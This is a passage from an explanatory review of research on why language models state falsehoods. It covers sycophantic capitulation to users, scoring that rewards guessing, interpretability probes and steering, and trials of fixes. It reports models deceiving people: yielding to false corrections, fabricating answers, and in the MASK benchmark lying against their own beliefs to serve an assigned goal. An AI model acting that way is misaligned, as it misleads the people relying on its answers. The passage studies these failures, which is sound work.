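The models had the correct fact, so a knowledge gap can't explain these errors. To check whether the right answer would come back, the researchers took 46 conversations in which Llama had just adopted a falsehood and asked the question again with different parts of the conversation in the prompt. Llama answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation and 42 times when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before the repeated question. Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference in the same test, partly because they often returned to the right answer even with the false claim still in the prompt.

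Llama loosely resembled the witnesses in Ackil and Zaragoza's study, in that an answer given under pressure affected later answers. But unlike the witnesses' memories, Llama's weights had not changed, and it usually got the fact right again once the conversation was removed.

Llama's errors meet the definition of a knowing falsehood, because the true answer returned once the pressure was gone. But the name may not suit all of them, because a model may change its answer when it treats a user's correction as evidence. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues kept a false claim in the conversation either as a plain assertion or as a quotation marked as unverified. The models repeated the falsehood in 70 of 167 cases with the assertion and 13 with the quotation. Responding to corrections is useful when they are right. A safeguard that asked the question again without the conversation removed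 the few persistent errors in its test, but the models then accepted none of the 200 genuine corrections, down from 163.

Larger models are much harder to talk out of a familiar fact. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pressed eight recent models to accept wrong answers over three turns, with thinking switched off. On easily checked factual questions, the models ended up endorsing the wrong answer only 1.3 per cent of the time. The facts were probably better known than those in Dutta's study, and the models were far larger than Dutta's, which ran locally and had at most 9 billion parameters.

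In their logic puzzles, large models do give way, and more often when the user's wrong answer takes more clues to refute. A model might have to work out which pet the Dane owns, after which the user insists that it is the dog. Ruling out the dog can take a single clue or a combination of as many as 16. The models accepted the wrong answer in 6 per cent of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48 per cent when they needed 12 or 16.

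Yang and colleagues then separated the harder puzzles by whether a model could usually solve them without pressure. Models conceded in 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5 per cent of those about puzzles they couldn't. With maximum thinking, the two models tested solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never conceded. In these cases, pressure mostly affected models when they had no reliable answer. But a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so extra thinking might help much less with a fact that isn't stored in the model's weights.

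Models can also fabricate when users insist. On 25 questions about quantities that nobody has measured, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the user's invented figure in 36 per cent of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.5 397B never did.

How a user states a false claim may matter a good deal even if the argument attached to it doesn't, which could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about wording. Dutta and colleagues compared a standard contradiction with 12 alternatives written by two people, each replacing the whole message. On average, the alternatives lowered the rate of false answers by 13 points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 in Llama 3.2 3B and 29 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, though the comparison used only 23 to 37 questions per model. Yang and colleagues kept the sentence that pushed the wrong answer the same and changed only what came before it. They found that fallacious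 arguments and emotional appeals were slightly less effective than simply repeating the wrong answer (13 against 15 per cent).

### Scoring that rewards guesses

The three pressures so far act while a model is answering, but scoring acts earlier, during training and when developers choose between models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those tests also encourage guessing.

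Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others. If it abstains whenever it doesn't know, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and makes 36 false statements. A penalty for errors can reverse this. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and t the confidence above which the test's designer wants the model to answer. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

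p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. An error loses one point when t is 0.5 and three points when t is 0.75. With the three-point penalty, the guessing model in the example would score 64 − 108 = −44, while the abstaining model would still score 60.

Scoring does not explain where the errors come from in the first place. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to match its training text will make some errors even if the text contains none. They imagine using the model to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors, by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Then:

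error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text at the chosen cut-off. The bound is easy to interpret for birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't recognise one it never learned. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is small. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A gap in knowledge is enough to cause these errors. Further training could then have taught the model to abstain, but the scoring rewarded guesses instead.

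This part of the argument, about incentives, is plausible but less secure because the researchers did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. It does help explain one of their examples. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model could have declined without penalty, so the prompt did not force it to invent a date. Years of right-or-wrong tests may still have contributed, since changing the prompt does not undo the effects of training.

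### False statements a model would otherwise deny

A model that invents a customer's mood has no true answer to give, but in other cases a model would state the truth if asked neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using 1,500 situations in which a true statement would conflict with another goal, such as writing a favourable press statement. The researchers recorded what a model said in each situation, then asked it about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They treated consistent neutral answers as the model's belief, and counted a lie when its statement under pressure contradicted that belief.

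Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2) of the situations. The researchers didn't count a lie if a model evaded the question or had no consistent belief, which keeps most guesses about unknown facts out of the total. They also avoided prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might change the model's belief. The lies they counted are therefore more convincing examples of knowing falsehoods than the answers Llama gave after a user had repeatedly corrected it.

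A MASK lie is not exactly the same as a knowing falsehood, because it only has to contradict the model's neutral answer, even if that answer is false. If a model wrongly believed that a bridge had opened in 1930 and gave the correct year under pressure, MASK would record a lie although the statement was true. The test also has no separate check for an intention to mislead, which is assumed because the situations imply one. GPT-4o's later reports offer some support for this assumption. When a follow-up question took it out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier statement, its answers matched the researchers' labels in 84 per cent of the clearly honest or dishonest cases.

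Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate when asked neutrally (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Part of the second correlation may come from the method, since larger models more often had a consistent belief to contradict. Even so, greater knowledge clearly did not reduce falsehoods under pressure, as it should have if pressure only exposed knowledge gaps.

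Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separated lies from ordinary errors by changing the model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions that it usually answered correctly, such as the capital of Australia, and told it to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its false answers to about the level of its ordinary errors. This suggests that instructed lies depend on components that aren't necessary for the remaining errors. But the heads may just help the model follow an instruction to say something false, so the result doesn't establish that the same components are involved when a model writes a misleading press statement. The team also applied related methods to a simulated salesperson and could make it more honest, though this usually reduced its sales.

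### Do models commit violations?

The nearest human equivalent is Reason's violation, the deliberate breaking of a rule. It fits forced fabrication awkwardly because the rule to complete every required field conflicts with the rule to claim only what the evidence supports. GPT-5.5 completed every field and so made an unsupported claim. Haiku made no unsupported claim but returned prose to software that required a form, which Usman points out would look like a crash. Either response could be a violation, depending on the rule applied.

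The category does point to HSE's remedy of checking whether the rule is workable. A form that requires a customer's mood when there is no record of the call is unworkable, and adding one option to each field stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers. That change was not enough to stop Sonnet, which also invented crowd reactions in prose, where no rule prevented an honest answer. Sonnet may have treated the likes as evidence of what people thought, which would be closer to what Reason calls a mistake.

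MASK's lies fit better, since the model contradicts its answer in neutral conditions to serve another goal. But where a developer's instructions push the model towards the falsehood, it breaks one rule by following another. The behavioural definition of a knowing falsehood does not require deciding which rule counts.

### A cause or a lower threshold?

A model may answer when the support for its best candidate passes some threshold, which pressure lowers. Under pressure, the model would then answer questions it had previously declined, while its answers to other questions stayed the same. This explanation fits GPT-5.5's forms and the low-confidence pain scores well. In both cases, the error required a lack of information as well as a demand for an answer. GPT-5.5 answered correctly when it had the transcript and abstained when the form allowed it, so providing the transcript or allowing abstention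 would have prevented the invention. It is therefore not useful to attribute the error to the knowledge gap or the pressure alone.

A lower threshold should also produce some more correct answers, because a model may abstain when it could have recalled the fact. PhantomFill and the pain transcripts couldn't show this benefit because they left the models nothing to recall. Their fabrication rates are therefore a poor estimate of how forcing an answer would affect answers to ordinary factual questions.

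A lower threshold for answering does not explain other results, because it would not have changed what the models said. Llama 3.2 3B had enough support to answer correctly before the user objected, and the models in MASK often gave the true answer when asked neutrally. The pressure changed which answer they gave, either by adding a false claim to the prompt or by giving them a goal that a true answer would not help them meet.

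"Pressure" therefore describes a situation rather than a single mechanism, and the same situation led GPT-5.5 to invent an answer and Haiku to refuse. It is still a cause in the practical sense that removing it prevents some errors, including some about facts the model has encoded. Adding the facts to the weights would not prevent the errors in that second group, because the weights already contain them.

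## Measurements inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. If knowledge gaps and recall failures are different kinds of error, the computation behind them should differ. Researchers can check this in open models, where they can record every number the model computes on the way to an answer.

### Probes, steering and tracing

A language model works in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and adds two things to them. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and components called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token separately and add associations stored in the weights. The activations h after layer l are:

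h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier like the ones used in the binding experiments. To build one, researchers record the model's activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label. They then test the probe on new answers. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A high score means that the activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but the model may not use it.

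Steering changes the activations while the model is answering. Researchers add a direction d, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

Researchers often calculate a direction as the average difference between the model's activations for two kinds of answer. If pushing the activations along that direction changes the answer, the direction can influence it, although a strong enough push may have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

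The third tool is tracing, in which researchers disable a component or replace its activations with those from another run, as Huan and Gur-Arieh did. This is the most direct way to find which parts of the model an error depends on.

### Missing facts and wrong choices

Earlier work had traced correct recall to two main steps. MLPs in the lower layers retrieve attributes of the subject, and attention heads in the upper layers select the one that answers the question. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might retrieve Sydney, Canberra and kangaroos, then select Canberra. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) investigated which step fails when the answer is false. They studied Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

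They converted each layer's MLP output for the subject directly into token scores, as if the computation ended there. They attributed an error to the selection step if the right answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and to weak knowledge of the subject otherwise. Selection accounted for 78 per cent of Llama-2's errors, 70 per cent of Pythia's and 33 per cent of GPT-J's.

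This test makes it easy for an error to count as faulty selection. The right answer only has to appear in the top 1 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary, which is 320 tokens, in one of 32 layers. A token with an independent random rank in each layer would pass the test by chance more than a quarter of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Ranks in real layers are not independent, so the true rate is probably lower, but some errors classed this way may involve no stored fact.

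Tracing gave the division more support. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name, kept the cases where this made the model prefer the right answer, and swapped individual activations between runs. Lower MLPs mattered most for the errors they had attributed to weak knowledge, and upper attention heads for those they had attributed to selection. The noise made the model prefer the right answer in 55 per cent of trials for selection errors but only 14 per cent for knowledge errors, as one would expect if the model had already come close to preferring the right answer in selection errors. Certainty separated the two groups less clearly. Yu and colleagues describe models as less certain when subject knowledge was weak, but their figures show slightly lower entropy for those errors (4.54 against 4.76), which means the models were slightly more certain.

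### From repeated answers to activations

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. Their categories covered 96 per cent of the errors of one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They then trained probes to detect each category from the model's activations as it generated a single answer.

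| Pattern | Criterion | Probe's AUROC in four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Mostly right | Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Mostly one wrong answer | Gives it at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | Right and wrong answers about equally frequent | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

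The probes were good at recognising questions that produced scattered answers but much worse at recognising those that kept producing the same false answer. Although the probes use the model's activations, they have a similar weakness to Farquhar's entropy score, which uses only the text of the answers.

Orgad and colleagues also used an error-detecting probe to choose among the 30 answers. For some questions that the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The activations can therefore indicate which answer is right even when the model seldom writes it. Similarly, Karim and colleagues could read the right word from activations when a model had mixed up its prompt.

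Probes transferred between sets of factual questions, but a probe trained on one task rarely found errors in a different kind of task any better than the model's output probabilities alone did. Probes seem to detect something specific to a skill, so one that works on trivia may be useless for arithmetic.

### Knowledge and certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), short for "hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes", is the most direct attempt to sort errors by internal properties. It classifies each error by whether the model has the knowledge to answer and how certain the model is of its wrong answer, which gives four types.

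| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment: confidently contradicts what it knows | Hesitation: seems to fail to retrieve the fact |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess: repeats a learned falsehood or invents something plausible | Informed hedging: gives a wrong answer with little confidence |

The study used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. After seeing three worked examples, each model answered each question from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, six times. The researchers counted a model as having the knowledge for a question if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if all six were wrong. They set aside the 3 to 5 per cent of questions with mixed results. The models had the knowledge for about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

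Simhi and colleagues tried to make the models give wrong answers despite knowing the right ones by asking the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some were written as if by a nervous user, some contained typing errors and a story about a student who only needs to pass, and others imitated ordinary requests. The models now got 4 to 6 per cent of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and 7 to 14 per cent of the known Natural Questions. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

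The researchers then tested whether the knowledge labels were meaningful. They averaged the activations for right and wrong answers separately and steered the model along the difference between the two averages, adjusting 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer and 5 to 7 per cent of those it made without knowing it. The highest correction rate they report is 22 per cent for the first group and under 8 per cent for the second.

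They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the entropy of meanings across sampled answers. For each measure they chose the threshold T that best separated right answers from wrong ones, by minimising:

number of wrong answers with certainty above T + number of right answers with certainty below T

Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge counted as certain. The share depended heavily on how certainty was measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 40 per cent by first-token probability and 20 per cent by entropy. With ordinary-looking prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to only about 9 per cent of the questions it could answer, so confident errors affected at most about 4 per cent of those questions.

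Confident errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge are still a serious problem for detectors, which can't find them by looking for missing knowledge or low confidence. These errors also recur across prompts. On Natural Questions, a model's confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 13 to 41 per cent, compared with 4 to 14 per cent for random samples of the same size from all its errors despite knowledge. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its confidence less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

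### A label for a question or for a prompt?

The type of error depends heavily on the prompt. When Simhi and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt on the same model, only 29 to 47 per cent of the errors despite knowledge that occurred with at least one prompt occurred with both. The overlap between different models was smaller, at 9 to 16 per cent on questions that both models could answer. An engineer therefore can't label a list of facts once and reuse the labels for other prompts or models.

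The internal signature of errors changed less between prompts than the set of questions the model got wrong. In Llama on TriviaQA, a probe trained to recognise errors under one kind of prompt lost less than 5 points under another. Different prompts may therefore disturb recall in similar ways while affecting different questions. But the researchers provoked all these errors on purpose, and they acknowledge that errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

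### Does successful steering prove stored knowledge?

Simhi and colleagues argue that steering can only work if the model already has the fact. The direction they add comes from other questions and contains nothing about Greenland's animals, so the words "polar bear" must come from the weights. This argument is good for answers that are hard to guess, but weaker when there are few possible answers. Steering also changed Mistral's answer about the location of the Java Trench, but there are so few oceans that almost any push away from "Pacific" has a fair chance of producing "Indian".

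Guesses of this kind could explain some of the 5 to 7 per cent of corrections where the model supposedly lacked the knowledge. In the rest, the model may have known the fact but failed to produce it in six attempts, just as models in Xia's study produced some words only after a hint.

Failed steering is even weaker evidence about what a model knows. Steering failed to correct about four fifths of the errors despite knowledge, even though the models had answered those same questions correctly six times out of six. A single average direction may be too crude to restore most facts.

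A difference between the two groups was also likely because of how the researchers chose them. In one group, the model had just given the right answer under a slightly different prompt, so that answer was probably close to being the most likely output. In the other, it had never given the right answer. The label predicts how an error responds to steering, but the experiment can't determine whether the facts in the second group are missing from the weights or only harder to reach. Calderon's encoding test, which supplies the passage around a fact, is better suited to that question. The difference is still useful for choosing a fix, since the same method worked about two to four and a half times as often on one group as on the other.

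### False answers that look like recall

A language model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text connects him most strongly with that city. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston but says she was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated.

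To separate the two, they stopped the model's attention from carrying information from the subject's name to later tokens, then measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. An error counts as associated if:

D(normal run, blocked run) > average D for correct answers

In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not. The proportions in Mistral-7B were similar.

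Inside the models, the associated errors resembled correct answers. The activations for the subject were about equally strong in both, and the same components influenced the output. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the final token's activations varied widely between questions for both correct answers and associated errors, with an average similarity of about 0.2. The activations for unassociated errors were more similar to each other (about 0.5), as if the wording of the question mattered more than the person it named.

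Cheang and colleagues then tested five signals that other researchers had used to detect false answers. The table gives the AUROC for separating each type of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
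| Final token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Popularity, in the last row, is the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. It involves no measurement of the model, yet it detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A probe that appears to detect falsehood may therefore largely be detecting obscure subjects.

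An overall score can hide this difference. A detector that scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score about 0.89 on LLaMA's mixture of errors (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69). But the mixture depends on what people ask about. Associated errors made up about 1 per cent of LLaMA's errors on the least popular subjects and about 29 per cent on the most popular. A detector tested mostly on obscure people would therefore do worse on the subjects users ask about most than its test score suggests.

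Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on examples of each type, LLaMA declined 82 per cent of new questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of those that had produced associated ones. The training that worked on unassociated errors also made it decline 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they are defined. The threshold selects errors that depend on the subject more than an average correct answer does, which excludes the errors least like correct recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements and point to the activations of the subject and final token as independent evidence. These aren't fully independent, since attention carries information from the subject to the final token. The poor detection scores are stronger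 evidence of the resemblance, because a probe can use any difference between the errors and correct answers.

Measurements inside a model also cannot guarantee that its answer is true, because facts can change while the weights stay the same. If a model learned the name of a company's chief executive before the company replaced her, it may still produce her name with all the internal signs of correct recall. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues more generally that factual truth lies outside the model, so in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. Such signals can still be useful on average, but catching a confident, well-learned falsehood requires checking an outside source.

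### Recognising a name

Models also have an internal signal for whether they recognise the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, programs that describe activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Nearly all the a's are zero for any given token, and b is a constant. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to work out what makes it active.

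One feature was active mostly for names the model knew facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another mostly for names it didn't, such as "Michael Joordan". The same two features separated known from unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and the second was more active for songs released after training ended. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between, where a model might well be most likely to recognise a name without knowing the fact.

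Steering these features can affect whether a model answers. The chat version of Gemma declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer when the known-name feature was turned up. Turning up the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter version made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could make it decline to discuss a famous player. Randomly chosen features served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

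These interventions were very strong, adding a direction about twice the size of the activations. Ferrando and colleagues also tried the reverse, altering Gemma's weights so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name direction. Gemma then declined to answer much less often. This is better evidence that Gemma relies on the direction in normal use, because altering the weights this way doesn't push activations far outside their usual range.

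Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more widely used model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model answers or says it doesn't know depending on circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines by default, but the circuits for known names override this, sometimes wrongly. A model could then answer a question about someone's birthday because it recognises the name, although it never stored the date.

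This mechanism could account for some fabrications without any outside pressure, and it suggests what a threshold for answering might consist of. But it is little help with associated errors, because Obama's name is familiar whether the model goes on to say Honolulu or Chicago.

### A taxonomy that GPT-2 did not reproduce

Some plausible sets of error types have no counterpart inside the model. Matic Korun proposed three types, based on how a model's activations form clusters of related meaning. In "centre-drift", a vague prompt leads to generic text. In a "wrong well", the model settles on the wrong meaning of an ambiguous prompt. In a "coverage gap", the prompt combines ideas that did not appear in the training data.

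In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) wrote 15 prompts to trigger each type in GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The prompts included "The", "The bank announced record levels of" and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". The model continued each prompt in 20 separate runs. The first two types differed significantly in at most 3 of the 20 runs on any measure. Coverage gaps were more distinct, with the weakest activations in 19 runs, but their difference from the vague prompts was significant in only four.

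The follow-up paper *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) rescaled the activations so that small differences would count for more. One measure separated the types in 90 per cent of runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only 5 per cent with 30. The first result had looked more reliable than it was because all 20 runs reused the same prompts. Another measure put the three types in the predicted order on average, but it distinguished the first two in only 3 of 20 runs after correction for multiple tests.

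Korun attributes the failure to the model's size and expects larger models to separate the types, but this has not been tested. A simpler explanation is that the prompts may not have caused the intended errors, since nobody checked whether they had. In one sample, GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a sensible reading rather than an error. The coverage-gap prompts also contain rare or invented words, which could affect the activations on their own. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against error types in general, but it is a good reason to test any internal signature on new prompts.

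### How many errors involve stored knowledge?

Yu, Simhi and Cheang all separate errors in which the model draws on relevant knowledge from errors in which it doesn't. They studied models of similar size, so one might expect similar proportions of each kind of error.

| Study | What puts an error in the "knowledge" group | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The right answer reaches the top 1 per cent of tokens in some layer | 33–78 |
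| Simhi and colleagues, TriviaQA | The model gives the right answer six times out of six under another prompt | 8–10 |
| Simhi and colleagues, Natural Questions | The same | 4–5 |
| Cheang and colleagues | The wrong answer depends strongly on the subject | 14–16 |

The figures for Simhi's study are calculated from its published rates for ordinary-looking prompts, assuming that questions the models had failed six times stayed wrong. The questions differed between the studies, but the definitions probably matter more. Yu's test accepts a faint trace of the right answer, while Simhi's requires the model to give it reliably. Cheang's doesn't involve the right answer. A model might say that Obama was born in Chicago whether or not it has stored Honolulu as his birthplace, so an associated error can be a recall failure or a knowledge gap.

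The studies agree more on which errors are distinctive. When a subject is unfamiliar, the model's activations are weaker or more uniform, and probes detect the resulting errors fairly easily. Errors about familiar subjects are harder to tell from correct answers, and it is less clear whether they form one type or several.

Almost all these measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that answered without thinking first. But Simhi and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-27B and found it at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. In Calderon's study, larger Gemma models had fewer knowledge gaps and more facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall. If that trend continues, the errors that probes detect best will make up a smaller share of the largest models' errors.

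## Trials of fixes matched to the type of error

The last of the three tests drawn from Panko's work is whether different types of error respond to different fixes. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues ran such a trial with 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers.

### Errors that another wording corrects

Healthy people often accept the false statement that Moses took animals on the Ark, and many answer "two" when asked how many of each kind he took. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this error, known as the Moses illusion, as a "semantic illusion" in 1981. If people were asked who built the Ark instead, they would name Noah.

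Kim and colleagues use "semantic illusion" for a confident wrong answer that a model corrects when the question is reworded. The comparison with the Moses question is loose, because that question contains a falsehood and the error is to accept it, whereas Kim's questions contain none. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses the term differently, for false answers plausible enough that software that compares meanings fails to detect them. "Recoverable error" is a clearer name for what Kim's team measured.

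Their rule starts from a question that a model has answered wrongly. The researchers ask it again under many conditions, which combine rewordings, instructions and settings for picking tokens, and then label the error:

- It is recoverable if at least one condition produces the right answer.
- It is openly uncertain if no condition produces the right answer and at least one produces "I don't know" or a hedged guess.
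- It is persistent if every condition produces a confident wrong answer. Kim's team calls this a confabulation.

Adding conditions can reclassify a persistent error as recoverable but never the reverse, so the count of persistent errors is an upper limit, as is any count of knowledge gaps.

An AI model wrote 30 rewordings of each question, and the researchers checked them for hints. Ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8), though some agreement was inevitable because the ten were among the 30. The labels also mostly stayed the same when the researchers changed how the software picked tokens. Llama's labels agreed across these settings 85 per cent of the time, even though its answers had identical wording only 34 per cent of the time.

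Stable labels can still be wrong about what a model has encoded. A single right answer is enough to classify an error as recoverable, and for the median recoverable question, Llama answered only 13 per cent of the rewordings correctly and Gemma 17 per cent. As in pass@k, more attempts mean more chances for a lucky guess. A model with a 5 per cent chance of guessing right on each attempt would be right at least once in 30 attempts 79 per cent of the time. For some recoverable errors, especially about years or countries, the model probably hasn't stored the fact.

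### Fourteen methods on two models

The team tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with short factual questions. Seven look for uncertainty, for example in disagreement between sampled answers or in the model's activations. Three add outside knowledge, such as evidence prepared by a larger model or edits to facts in the weights.

The researchers labelled the errors twice, once using three instructions that asked only for a short answer, and once with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The correction rates are for the uncertainty-based methods and count only errors that a method had detected.

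| Type of error | Share of errors, answer only (%) | Share with "I don't know" invited (%) | Corrected, answer only (%) | Corrected, "I don't know" invited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62 | 64 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Persistent | 36 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Openly uncertain | 2 | 32 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

These methods missed about a third of the recoverable and persistent errors under answer-only labels. As a rough estimate, they would therefore correct 19 per cent of all recoverable errors and 3 per cent of all persistent ones. Only the methods that add outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the persistent errors they detected, about 20 per cent. That is low for methods meant to supply missing facts, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the fact the model needed.

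The fall in persistent errors from 36 to 4 per cent is only a change of label. A single "I don't know" under any condition reclassifies an error as openly uncertain, even if the model still gives the original false answer to the original question. The change does suggest that some of the persistent errors may have been forced fabrications, because the first three instructions required a name or a short phrase and did not allow the model to decline. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how often the models declined, not just whether they ever did.

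Detection has a related weakness. The uncertainty-based methods gave their highest scores to openly uncertain answers, where readers can already see the doubt. They missed half of the few errors that remained persistent after the invitation, compared with 36 per cent of the recoverable ones. Methods that used activations detected persistent errors better than those that used only the text.

### Different causes or different difficulty?

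One objection is that the main result is circular, because persistent errors are defined as those that rewording doesn't correct, so methods based on prompting would be expected to fail on them. The researchers reply that they used the rewordings only to assign labels. The methods received the original question without the rewordings or the labels. The gap also appears with methods that don't reword anything, including some that work on activations.

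This answers the objection that the team ran the same test twice, but recoverable errors still start with an advantage. For a typical recoverable error, the model already answers 13 to 17 per cent of the rewordings correctly, so rewording the question alone would correct some recoverable errors and no persistent ones. The uncertainty-based methods did better, at about 30 per cent, but much of the gap between the two types existed before anyone applied a fix.

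A crossover, in which one fix works better on recoverable errors and another works better on persistent ones, would be stronger evidence for two causes. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different processes. Kim's team didn't find one, since even the methods that add outside knowledge corrected recoverable errors more often than persistent ones. The results therefore fit two causes, but also a single scale from easy errors to hard ones. Such a scale is still useful to an engineer, because about ten rewordings can show whether a simple fix is worth trying.

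### Better at mathematics, worse at facts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a fix that helps with one type of error and makes others worse. Their test has separate sets of questions for wrong or conflicting knowledge, missing knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They compared the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained further on worked solutions to school mathematics problems.

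The training lowered the error rate on mathematics from 95.0 to 89.1 per cent, but raised it from 43 to 67 per cent on wrong or conflicting knowledge, from 12 to 30 per cent on missing knowledge, and from 35 to 62 per cent on instructions. A version trained to follow instructions had an error rate 4.5 points lower on wrong or conflicting knowledge and did no better at mathematics. Giving the basic model three worked examples instead of one changed no rate by more than 0.3 points.

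This trade-off is real, but it is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. Wu and colleagues assigned types to sets of questions, not to individual errors, so a model could fail a "knowledge" question for any reason. The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that narrow training can also damage stored facts and the tendency to follow instructions. The result isn't evidence against having a model generate reasoning before it answers a factual question, because doing so doesn't change the model's weights.

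### Supplying documents

The most common way to add outside knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. RAG should help most with knowledge gaps.

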